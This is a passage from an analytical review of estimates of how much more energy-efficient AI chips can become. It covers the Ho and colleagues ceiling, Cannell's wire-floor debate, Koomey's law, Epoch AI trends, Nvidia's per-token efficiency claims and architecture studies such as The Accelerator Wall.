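Skipping the conversion gives a misleading 3,400-fold figure, 16 times larger than 207. That factor of 16 comes entirely from comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the future chip with 16-bit arithmetic on the present one, not from better hardware. Someone who does 16-bit work today and switches to 4-bit work on the ideal chip would get 3,400 times as many operations per joule, but they could get much of the factor of 16 now by switching to 4-bit arithmetic.

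Real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, at the same 700 watts. That is 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/J, compared with 5.6 × 10^12 under the square rule. Halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles the rate on AI chips, because their internal data paths carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle and so can carry twice as many numbers of half the length.

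The energy figures point the same way. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, and only about 0.15 of that goes on the operation itself. If the arithmetic follows the square rule and everything else shrinks in proportion to the number of bits, halving the bits gives a gain of 2.2-fold. (The H100's 8-bit figure divides its top speed by its rated power. If the chip actually draws less than 700 watts in 8-bit mode, the true gain is a little larger.)

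So one model and one chip give a different headroom for each format:

| Format | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | H100 (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207-fold |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 415-fold |
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^12 (if its speed doubled again) | about 830-fold |

The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, so the last row is hypothetical. Headroom doubles at each step, from 207-fold to 830-fold, because the square rule quadruples the ideal chip's ceiling, while the rule applied to the H100 only doubles its figure. If the ceiling only doubled too, headroom would be 830-fold in every row.

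The 16-bit estimate of 207 is probably the most reliable of the three. The model leaves out data movement, which would dominate at 4 bits because the arithmetic is so simple. This omission causes less error at 16 bits.

The same correction changes estimates based on thermodynamics. Using the H100's actual 8-bit figure as the baseline raises Forethought's headroom estimate from 6.5 to 7.0 orders of magnitude, although the ceiling is unchanged.

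Which row applies depends on how few bits AI models can work with. Training needs more bits than inference (running a finished model) because it repeatedly changes each of the model's weights by a tiny amount, and a change too small for the weight's last digit to record is lost. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and writer, estimated in the essay *Brain Efficiency* that learning needs 5 to 8 bits per weight and that running a trained model needs far fewer. Engineers partly get around the problem by keeping a master copy of the weights in a longer format and multiplying in a shorter one.

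When Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023, 8-bit training was possible and several groups had proposed 4-bit methods. DeepSeek later did most of the training arithmetic for V3, released in late 2024, in FP8. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format and reported accuracy close to its 8-bit run. Inference in 4 bits is already common. For example, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format. Estimates should now start from the FP8 row for training hardware and from FP8 or FP4 for inference.

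### Cannell's estimate

*Brain Efficiency* also contains a rival estimate of the headroom, based on how far GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing, are from their own limit. Cannell's main subject was the human brain. If the brain is already near the physical limits, computers that match it will have little room left to improve, and better hardware alone will not put AI far ahead.

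A reliable switch needs about one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, which is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. A 2021 GPU whose transistors each switched with one electron would draw about 1 watt. Real ones drew more than 100 watts, about two orders of magnitude above the limit. But each transistor must also drive some wire, which Cannell estimated would take perhaps another ten electronvolts. That leaves room for about one order of magnitude of improvement. Cannell expected even less than a tenfold cut in energy, alongside a hundredfold rise in the number of transistors per unit of area. Such a chip would run too hot to use all at once, so parts of it would have to stay switched off.

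Cannell's estimate of one to two orders of magnitude is lower than Ho and colleagues' 207-fold because it covers "all the same logic at the same speed and error rates". Cannell therefore holds the number of switches per operation fixed, while Ho and colleagues let it fall. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch on each tick, one switch with its wiring takes about 4.8 × 10^-17 joules, and a 16-bit operation takes about 15,000 switches. At the 207-fold ceiling, a switch with its wiring takes about 7 × 10^-19 joules and an operation takes 4,800 switches. The 207-fold gain is therefore a 67-fold gain per switch multiplied by a 3-fold cut in switches. If half of the transistors switch on each tick, as Cannell assumed, the split becomes 13-fold and 15-fold. In both cases the gain per switch falls inside Cannell's range of 10 to 100.

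Estimates of how close chips are to their energy floor depend heavily on the share of transistors that switch on each clock tick, which nobody outside the chip companies knows. Cannell later compared Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics chip from 2022, with a floor of about 2 × 10^-18 joules per switch, a figure from the engineering literature on the end of CMOS that includes short local wires. If half the transistors switch, the 4090 uses 5.3 × 10^-18 joules per switch, less than three times the floor. A critic did the same calculation for the processor in an iPhone 14 and got 4.5 × 10^-19, which is below the floor. Cannell answered that the real share is probably lower than half, since much of a chip is memory or specialised circuitry that sits idle. If a tenth switch, the phone chip is almost exactly at the floor and the 4090 is 13 times above it. The phone figures were guesses, but they suggest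 that either the floor is set too high or some chips are already very close to it.

### Whether wires have a floor

The sharper dispute was about wires. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. Moving a bit along the row means copying it from tile to tile, and each copy loses one bit's worth of energy. At one electronvolt per tile, a millimetre of wire uses about 100 femtojoules per bit. That might fall to 10 at a tenth of a volt with elaborate error correction. Measured wires on real chips use tens to hundreds of femtojoules per millimetre, which Cannell called an excellent match.

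The C × V² formula also gives 100 femtojoules for a millimetre of present wire at 0.7 volts, so measuring today's wires cannot show which picture is right. The two differ about future wires. At the midpoints of the ranges that Ho and colleagues used, a millimetre of future wire takes about 4 femtojoules. At the optimistic ends it takes 0.2, a fiftieth of Cannell's lowest figure. If the tile picture is right, much of the 207-fold headroom disappears.

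In the 2023 post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found the essay persuasive, offered money to anyone who would check it. More than a hundred technical comments followed. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Ho paper, was one of the four winners.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist and another of the winners, argued against dividing the wire into tiles. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, because it travels at a good fraction of the speed of light. The whole wire therefore rises in voltage together and holds a single bit. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for merging different states into one, and the 100,000 supposed tiles were never in different states. Byrnes added that a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance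 per unit length are enough to predict its behaviour, without the wavelength of its electrons.

Erdil proposed testing Cannell's figure by looking for a real cable that beats it, but doubted that one would. Another contestant analysed a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long, with an insulated core inside a metal sheath. Using the cable's rated losses and the standard formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry, the contestant calculated an energy use of about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's lower figure.

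Cannell replied that the essay had always exempted signals that travel as waves, such as light in a fibre, and that its floor applied to wires packed as tightly as possible. A coaxial cable is thousands of times too thick to go on a chip. Cannell regretted calling the floor "fundamental" and described it instead as a trade-off between size and energy. As evidence, Cannell noted that nerve fibres and copper wires use similar energy per bit and per unit length, though they developed independently.

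The reply is partly persuasive, because the cable result is a theoretical minimum for a thick cable, and equipment that actually sends data over such cables uses far more energy. But it also concedes the part of the claim that matters for headroom, because it allows for better wires that take up more space. Ho and colleagues model exactly this trade-off, with ranges for capacitance and voltage. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid", after giving a talk in its favour. This verdict doesn't settle the physics, because Gietelink Oldenziel judged as a self-described layman and awarded the prizes for moving the debate forward. But Byrnes's argument is ordinary circuit theory, and Cannell never showed where it fails.

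Byrnes also explained that real wires still use so much energy because chips run them at the same voltage as transistors. A transistor needs around half a volt to switch reliably at room temperature, while a wire could carry a readable signal at under a thousandth of a volt. Energy scales with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly a million times more than they need. Closing that gap would take billions of microscopic voltage converters, or a new kind of switch that works at a millivolt. Byrnes thought some such device was possible in principle but did not expect one soon.

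The two sides disagree less about wires than their argument suggests, as long as chips keep using ordinary transistors. Byrnes's rough estimate for wires at transistor voltages was close to Cannell's. Ho and colleagues let the voltage fall to about a quarter of a volt at the midpoint of their range, half of what Byrnes thinks a transistor needs. Holding it at 0.5 volts, with the other inputs at their midpoints, cuts the headroom from 410-fold to about 150-fold.

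## Estimates extrapolated from chips already sold

A forecaster can plot the efficiency of chips already sold and extend the trend, rather than model transistors and wires. The data are good because every chip has a rated speed and power. But the trend doesn't show where improvement will stop, and its slope depends on how the forecaster defines efficiency.

### Koomey's law

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that the number of computations per unit of electricity had doubled every 1.6 years since the start of the computer age, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. In *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (Electronic Design, 2016), Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD estimated that this efficiency rose more than ten-billion-fold from the mid-1940s to 2000.

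Koomey's law had already stopped holding when Koomey published it. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* explains that the 2011 paper had not looked closely at the years after 2000. Reanalyzing the same data showed efficiency doubling every 2.6 years in that period, and new AMD figures for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the same slower trend. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of falling voltages, dating it to about 2000, five or six years earlier than Kaarsberg and Shankar do.

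Extending the original line from 2000 to 2020 would have predicted a 5,800-fold gain. At the slower rate the gain was about 200-fold, so the forecast would have been 28 times too high. The data had been steady for half a century up to 2000 and showed no sign of the slowdown.

These figures describe computers running at full output, which most computers do only 1% or 2% of the time. Koomey and Naffziger found that efficiency in typical use, including idling and sleep, improved faster between 2008 and 2016 than efficiency at full output. The full-output figure is probably the better guide for AI hardware, since its owners try to keep it busy.

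Supercomputers, which also run near full output, show a similar trend. In *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that the best efficiency among supercomputers from 2008 to 2023 doubled every 2.29 years. The machines' speed doubled every 1.85 years, faster than efficiency, so their power use rose too. According to the University of Granada, the data came from 9,682 entries in the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking of the fastest computers.

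### The trend in AI chips

AI chips have improved a little faster. Epoch AI found in 2024, and still reported in 2026, that the leading chips improve by 40% a year when measured with 16-bit numbers, which means doubling about every two years.

*Energy Efficiency of Servers* (Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues, 2025), a study for a group of governments that works on efficient appliances, estimates that the energy efficiency of AI chips improved by 49% a year over the past decade, also with 16-bit numbers. General-purpose servers improved by 26% a year. The study attributes the gains first to smaller circuits and second to better memory, and for AI chips it also gives a key role to designs made specially for machine learning.

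How much those designs matter is easy to see in Nvidia's own specifications:

| Nvidia chip | Year | 16-bit operations per second | Watts | FLOP/J | Gain over previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 300 | 7.1 × 10^10 | |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 300 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 5.9-fold |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 400 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 1.9-fold |
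| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.8-fold |
| GB200's GPU (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1,200 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 1.5-fold |

The V100 was Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once instead of one pair at a time. That change raised efficiency more than the three later generations combined. As a result, efficiency rose by 53% a year up to 2024 when measured from the P100, but by 26% a year when measured from the V100, which came out a year later.

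The last step in the table is the smallest. At 40% a year, the GB200's GPU should have been about twice as efficient as the H100 after two years, but it was 1.5 times as efficient. The 40% figure may therefore be slightly too high for the next decade, unless another change as large as tensor cores comes along. However, five chips from one company are a small sample, and Epoch AI's trend also covers chips from Google and others.

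Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed per AI chip rose by 36% a year. Chips also draw more power than they used to, so for any fixed set of chips, efficiency must have risen more slowly than speed. Yet Epoch AI's estimate of efficiency growth is higher, at 40% a year. The two trends must therefore cover different chips, most likely because the 40% figure follows only the most efficient ones.

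### From a trend to a headroom figure

To turn a trend into an estimate of headroom, a forecaster needs a growth rate, a starting date and a stopping rule. If the stopping rule is a number of years, headroom is the rate compounded over that time. If it is a ceiling taken from another source, the trend shows when chips will reach it.

The next table shows both calculations for each trend. The last column starts from the H100 in 2022 and uses the 207-fold ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS.

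| Trend | Gain per year | Gain after 15 years | Year the 207-fold headroom would run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey, before 2000 | 54% | 660-fold | 2034 |
| Coroamă and colleagues, AI chips | 49% | 400-fold | 2035 |
| Epoch AI, leading AI chips | 40% | 160-fold | 2038 |
| Prieto and colleagues, supercomputers | 35% | 94-fold | 2040 |
| Koomey, after 2000 | 31% | 55-fold | 2042 |
| Coroamă and colleagues, general servers | 26% | 32-fold | 2045 |

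The gains after 15 years differ by a factor of 20, though every rate comes from real machines. The dates when the trends reach the ceiling are closer together because growth compounds, so even a large error in the ceiling moves the date by only a few years. If the true ceiling were 1,000-fold, the 40% trend would reach it in 2043 instead of 2038.

A trend can show how fast engineers have progressed but not where they will have to stop, because the years before a limit may look like any others. Coroamă and colleagues decline to make a rigorous projection more than five years ahead because the uncertainty becomes too great.

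Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years, mostly through better chip design. They used this figure to judge whether AI could do most human work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and that 2023 hardware was about five orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain in both energy and cost. An improvement of two orders of magnitude would leave a gap of about three.

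They cited long-run trends and the lack of any real successor to the transistor. A 100-fold gain over 15 years is 36% a year, which almost exactly matches the supercomputer trend and is slightly below Epoch AI's 40%. They called 100-fold an upper limit, but extending the 40% trend over the same period gives 160-fold. They also doubted that AI would speed up progress much, because energy efficiency was already close to the physical limits of semiconductors.

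Their figure is close to the 207-fold ceiling, but it is a 15-year projection, so both could easily be right. The 2023 judgement has held up well so far. A 36% pace would have made the GB200's GPU 1.8 times as efficient as the H100, and the actual gain in 16-bit arithmetic was slightly smaller.

### A trend with a physical stopping rule

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to build a stopping point into the trend they extrapolated. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They began with 21 chip features that might drive speed and found that transistor size and the number of cores, the small processors that work side by side on a GPU, were enough to explain 95% of the variation in speed (on a logarithmic scale).

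Doubling the number of cores multiplies speed by about 1.9 in the fitted formula. Halving the transistor size multiplies it by only 1.3 if the core count stays the same, but smaller transistors also leave room for more cores. The formula works fairly well on the H100, which was not in the data. It gives about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the chip's 16,896 cores, compared with Nvidia's specification of 6.7 × 10^13.

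The model then runs the trends forward until they hit two limits:

- Transistors stop shrinking. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treat 0.7 nanometres as a hard floor, since researchers had built a transistor with a fin about that wide and a silicon atom is not much smaller. They draw the actual limit at random from a range centred on about 1.5 nanometres.
- Designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well. The leanest GPU in the data had 600,000 transistors per core, and the leanest one used for machine learning had about 2.4 million, so they place the limit mostly between those two.

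Across 1,000 random draws, the median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Projected speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. These figures are for 32-bit operations and exclude tensor cores.

That ceiling leaves between 1.5-fold and 15-fold headroom over the H100. A year later, Besiroglu co-authored the paper that put headroom at 207-fold. The two results don't conflict, because the first is a limit on speed per chip and the second is a limit on operations per joule. A chip that runs ten times faster on ten times the power is no more efficient, and a chip at its maximum speed could still become more efficient if its voltage fell.

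Chips have already entered the predicted range. AMD's MI300X, released in late 2023, does 1.6 × 10^14 32-bit operations per second, three times what the formula gives for its 19,456 cores. AMD achieved this partly by having each core do more work per clock cycle and partly by stacking chips, which the model leaves out. Tensor cores matter even more, allowing the H100 to do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. AI developers could therefore reach the top of the predicted range, though in a shorter number format, less than a year after the forecast.

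The fitted rate of improvement affects the predicted ceiling as well as the date it is reached. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model for the median GPU instead of the best ones, performance levelled off higher, at 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, because the median GPU had been improving faster. They noted that this makes no sense, since both kinds of chip are subject to the same physical limits, and they put more trust in the figure for top chips.

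Another weakness is that the model measures transistor size by the "process size" on a manufacturer's label, such as 5 nanometres, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu admit seems to be a made-up term. In their data, process size closely tracked the smallest real dimension of transistors. But neighbouring transistors on the most advanced chips of 2023 were 48 nanometres apart, and the industry's roadmap reduces that distance by only a fifth by 2037. If spacing is the measure that matters, the shrinking that the model predicts by 2030 will happen much more slowly, or not at all.

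### Nvidia's gains per token

Nvidia prefers to measure efficiency by the energy used per token, a word fragment that a language model reads or writes. Its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) charts the energy needed to produce one token with a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). This falls from 42,000 joules on Kepler chips from 2014 to 17,640 on Pascal, 1,200 on Volta, 150 on Ampere, 10 on Hopper and 0.4 on Blackwell. Nvidia calls this a 100,000-fold gain in ten years. The gain from Pascal onwards is 44,100-fold, presumably the source of the 45,000-fold gain since 2016 reported by Energy Magazine (2026). The 16-bit efficiency of the same chips rose 29-fold.

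The investment firm BOND published a more detailed version of Nvidia's figures, comparing data centres of roughly equal cost from 2016 and 2024. The 2016 one has 46,000 Pascal chips and draws 37 megawatts; the 2024 one has 11,000 Blackwell chips and draws 21 megawatts. Tokens per unit of energy rise 50,000-fold. Together with the chip specifications, these figures are enough to split the gain into parts:

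| Part of the gain, Pascal to Blackwell | Factor |
|---|---|
| More 16-bit operations per joule on the chip | 30 |
| Numbers with 4 bits instead of 16 | 4 |
| Counting operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero | 2 |
| Less power used outside the chips | 1.6 |
| More tokens for each rated operation | 130 |
| All of them multiplied together | about 50,000 |

Only the first row is an improvement in hardware efficiency as Ho and colleagues measure it. (Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a separate breakdown that also gives shorter number formats a large share.) The second and third rows account for a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI computing had grown 1,000-fold in eight years. According to IoT World Today, the claim compares 19 trillion operations per second on Pascal with 20,000 trillion on Blackwell. The Pascal figure is a 16-bit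 speed, while the Blackwell figure is a 4-bit speed that also assumes half of the numbers are zeros.

The last row is the largest and the hardest to interpret. By BOND's figures, the Pascal data centre could have performed about 6 × 10^14 operations in the time it took to produce each token, and the Blackwell data centre about 5 × 10^12. The model needs about the same number of operations per token on both, so the Pascal chips must have spent more than 99% of their time waiting for data. With 16-bit numbers, the model takes up 3.6 terabytes. A Pascal P100 chip has 16 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be spread over at least 225 chips that exchange results over slow links. Stored in 4 bits, the model fits on five Blackwell chips.

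Part of this factor of 130 is therefore real hardware progress in memory and in the links between chips, which FLOP/J does not measure. Another part comes from better software, and the rest from choosing a test that the older chip was never meant for, since nobody in 2016 had a model of that size. This choice of test affects training figures less. Nvidia claimed a gain of up to 2,000-fold over a decade for training models like GPT-4, and Energy Magazine gives 3,000-fold since 2016. The larger of these is a fifteenth of the inference figure.

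Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts the total gain in tokens per megawatt at a millionfold over six generations. That fits a count from Kepler to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, with a 100,000-fold gain up to Blackwell and another 10-fold gain from Blackwell to Rubin. However, published figures for the last step vary widely. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives Rubin up to 10 times Blackwell's efficiency, or 35 times with an added type of processor. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives up to 30 times for AI agents that write code, and Energy Magazine mentions up to 100 times. Using the 100-fold figure would raise the total gain from a millionfold to ten-millionfold.

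Much of the flexibility in these estimates comes from how fast each user gets an answer. A system that serves many people slowly can process their requests together and keep its chips busy, while one that answers each person quickly leaves its chips idle more of the time. Newer systems have their biggest advantage when each user needs a fast answer. Nvidia's 2025 report compares two systems from the same Blackwell generation, one with 8 linked chips and 8-bit numbers, the other with 72 linked chips and 4-bit numbers. The larger system is 2 to 130 times as efficient, depending on how much the customer values speed.

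Software can also raise tokens per joule on machines already installed. SiliconANGLE reported that the cloud company CoreWeave increased throughput per megawatt on its GB200 racks more than fourfold in three months. IT Brief New Zealand reported Nvidia's claim that software alone had brought up to a fivefold gain in one month on the model DeepSeek V4. Chips that improve 40% a year take almost five years to achieve a fivefold gain.

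### How the metric changes the headroom

The token figures from Pascal to Blackwell show a 3.8-fold gain a year. If tokens per joule and FLOP/J were the same thing, chips improving at that rate would use up the 207-fold headroom in four years. Extending the token trend for ten years would give a gain of more than 600,000-fold, nearly as large as Forethought's estimate from the Landauer limit. The two are close only by coincidence, because most of the token gain came from sources that neither headroom estimate includes, and several of those sources are nearly exhausted.

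Power used outside the chips is the easiest to check. Power usage effectiveness is the power a whole data centre draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws. Nvidia puts it at about 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin. Perfect cooling would bring it to 1.0, so less than a tenth of a Rubin site's power is left to save. Number formats have gone from 16 bits to 4, which is two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Chips can probably still cut a good deal of the time they spend waiting for data, but that time can't fall below zero.

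Some newer measures count finished work instead of tokens. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while answering each one fast enough. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that industry-wide capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. These figures cover capacity, not energy, but they show the same split on a small scale, with more than a third of the growth, counted in doublings, coming from something other than extra arithmetic.

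Headroom can also be measured by price. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expected the price of computing to level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. That figure matches Forethought's headline number, but it is a forecast of price and includes savings from specialised chips and a more efficient industry.

Physics limits the number of operations per joule, though the exact limit is uncertain. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for useful work per joule, because nobody knows the minimum amount of arithmetic a given task needs.

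## Architecture studies and the system boundary

The choice of system boundary matters most in studies of chip architecture, which is the arrangement of arithmetic circuits, memory and wires. Estimates of the remaining gain in those studies range from under 2-fold to 1,000-fold.

### What it takes to move a number

Ho and colleagues collected typical energy figures for chips of the early 2020s. The table shows these figures converted to picojoules (pJ) per 16-bit number, alongside the energy used by the arithmetic.

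| What the energy pays for | Per bit | Per 16-bit number | Equivalent in 16-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Sending data across a chip | 0.6 pJ | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
| Reading data from DRAM, the main memory | 5 pJ | 80 pJ | about 530 |
| Sending data to another chip | 1–10 pJ | 16–160 pJ | about 110–1,070 |

Ho and colleagues present these figures as illustrations that vary with the hardware and the task. Their figure for crossing a chip, 0.6 picojoules, is probably too low for the largest chips. At 0.1 picojoules per millimetre, it corresponds to 6 millimetres of wire, while the H100 is nearly 30 millimetres across.

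Reading memory took about as much energy relative to arithmetic a decade earlier. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, showed figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz had published in 2014 for an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiplication and addition took 1.5 picojoules in total. Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM took 320 picojoules, as much as about 430 operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. Arithmetic now takes about a fifth as much energy as it did then, and DRAM access about a quarter.

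The energy needed to read a number depends mostly on how far it has to travel. According to the same talk, reading a 32-bit number took 640 picojoules from DRAM, 50 from a large memory on the chip, and 5 from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuit. Designers therefore try to fetch each number from DRAM once and use it many times.

The H100 can read 3.4 terabytes a second from memory, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers, and do 989 trillion operations a second. To run at full speed, it has to do about 580 operations for every number it fetches. At that rate the arithmetic takes about 148 watts and the memory about 136. The links to other chips add between 7 and 72 watts. The remaining 340 to 410 of the chip's 700 watts go into moving numbers around the chip, reading its small on-chip memories, and control.

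Newer hardware needs slightly more data reuse. The GPU in Nvidia's GB200 reads 8 terabytes a second and has to do about 625 operations per number it reads. If reading a bit from DRAM still takes 5 picojoules, memory accounts for 27% of the GPU's power, up from 19% on the H100.

Language models make this reuse difficult. To produce one token, the chip fetches each weight, which takes 80 picojoules, and uses it in one multiplication and one addition, which together take 0.3 picojoules. Users served together can share each fetch, but it takes about 270 of them for the arithmetic to use as much energy as the fetching. The chip also stores working data for each conversation, which other users can't share. *AI+HW 2035* describes running language models as "largely memory bound" for both reasons.

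Experts still give conflicting answers about where the energy goes. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data dominates AI's energy use, while Dally said that most of the demand comes from computation. Dally was answering a question about clusters, so he was probably comparing computation with traffic between chips, which takes at most about a tenth of the H100's power. Sze included memory and movement within the chip, and by the H100's numbers both claims are correct.

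### How the boundary changes the headroom

If arithmetic takes 30% of a system's energy, an arithmetic circuit that is 200 times as efficient cuts arithmetic's energy use to 0.15% of the original total but leaves the other 70% unchanged. The system then uses about 30% less energy and does about 1.4 times as much work per joule. A circuit that used no energy would barely improve on that. For the 200-fold better circuit to make the whole system 100 times as efficient, arithmetic would have to take 99.5% of the energy to begin with.

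The 207-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues uses different system boundaries for its baseline and its ceiling. The baseline is the full 700 watts of an H100, including its memory, or about 0.71 picojoules per 16-bit operation. The ceiling, 0.0034 picojoules, includes little besides the arithmetic circuit. The next table keeps both figures and varies only what is assumed to improve.

| What the estimate compares | Now | Later | Headroom |
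|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuit now and at the ceiling | 0.15 pJ | 0.0034 pJ | 44-fold |
| Whole chip, if only the arithmetic improves | 0.71 pJ | 0.57 pJ | 1.3-fold |
| Whole chip, if everything else improves 10-fold | 0.71 pJ | 0.060 pJ | 12-fold |
| Whole chip now, arithmetic circuit alone at the ceiling (as published) | 0.71 pJ | 0.0034 pJ | 207-fold |

The published 207-fold gain is the product of a 44-fold gain in arithmetic and a 4.7-fold gain from cutting the energy used by everything else on the chip to almost nothing. That cut is defensible for a ceiling, because there is no physical minimum energy for moving a bit, but it is much harder to defend as a forecast. To reach even half of the 207-fold gain, everything outside the arithmetic circuit would have to become about 160 times as efficient.

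Widening the boundary to the server halves the starting efficiency. Dally's slides list a server with eight H100s at 11.3 kilowatts, of which the GPUs use 5.6 and the processors, switches, network cards and fans use the rest. Comparing that server with the same ceiling would give headroom of about 420-fold.

### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied how much designers of accelerators, chips specialised for one kind of task, could still gain once transistors stopped improving. They measured how well whole chips do a particular job, including both arithmetic and data movement.

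Fuchs and Wentzlaff separated the contribution of a chip's design from that of its transistors. From the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, they fitted formulas for the number of transistors a chip can keep active, given its area, manufacturing generation, clock speed and power limit. They used these formulas to estimate how much gain better transistors alone should bring from one chip to another. They then divided the measured gain by this expected gain and called the result the chip specialization return. A return of 1 means that the newer design uses its transistors no better than the old one.

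Between 2012 and 2016, Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times faster per unit of area. Better transistors explained a 307-fold gain, leaving only a 1.7-fold return from better design. The most efficient video decoders had design returns below 1. Graphics chips improved 13- to 16-fold over five manufacturing generations, but their design returns were 1.0 to 1.6.

Neural networks were the exception. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after purchase, better design brought returns of up to 6-fold within about four years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this to level off as the field matured. Returns shrink because some tasks, like Bitcoin's fixed calculation, allow few different circuits, while others gain mainly from more parallel units, which take more transistors, according to a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects.

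Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected the limit by plotting the best chips for each task against what their transistors allowed. They extended the trend to 5-nanometre chips, which the industry's roadmap treated at the time as the last generation. They used a straight line for the optimistic figure and a logarithmic curve, which flattens out, for the pessimistic one.

| Task and type of chip | Speed gain so far | Further speed gain | Further efficiency gain |
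|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, custom chips | 64-fold | 3–130-fold | 1.2–14-fold |
| Graphics, GPUs | 16-fold | 1.4–2.5-fold | 1.4–1.7-fold |
| Neural networks, FPGAs | 22.5-fold | 2.1–3.4-fold | 2.7–3.5-fold |
| Bitcoin mining, custom chips | 600-fold | 2–20-fold | 1.4–5-fold |

These are the lowest headroom figures in the architecture literature covered here, partly because of where they assume transistor shrinking stops. The H100 is already a 5-nanometre chip, and manufacturers have since gone further. Ho and colleagues assume transistors keep shrinking well past that.

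The other reason is that these studies hold the task fixed. The H100 does 20 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the 16-nanometre P100, far more than the 1.4 to 1.7-fold gain projected for graphics. Nvidia got much of that improvement by adding tensor cores for a different job, so it doesn't refute the projection. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had found the same pattern in Bitcoin mining, where most of the design gains came from switching to a new type of chip, which they described as a one-time boost.

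### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Dally attributed much less of a decade of Nvidia's gains to transistors. His 2023 talk compared the K20X of 2012 with the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5-fold | 12.5-fold |
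| Newer manufacturing | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Skipping zeros | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Twice the chip area | | 2-fold |
| All of them multiplied together | 1,000-fold | 4,800-fold |

Dally estimates that energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold up to the B200. That is about a quarter of the speed gain, which he rounds to 5,000-fold, so the B200 must use about four times as much power as the chip it is compared with. Much of the efficiency gain comes from easier arithmetic, with shorter number formats contributing 32-fold and skipping zeros 2-fold. Without these, about 20-fold remains over twelve years, or 28% a year, which is below Epoch AI's 40% for leading chips at a fixed 16 bits.

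The two accounts of transistors conflict less than they appear to. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an 11-fold increase that Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count as a transistor gain. Dally's 2.5-fold gain for manufacturing is too small to include it, so his other rows must contain gains that designers could achieve only because they had more transistors.

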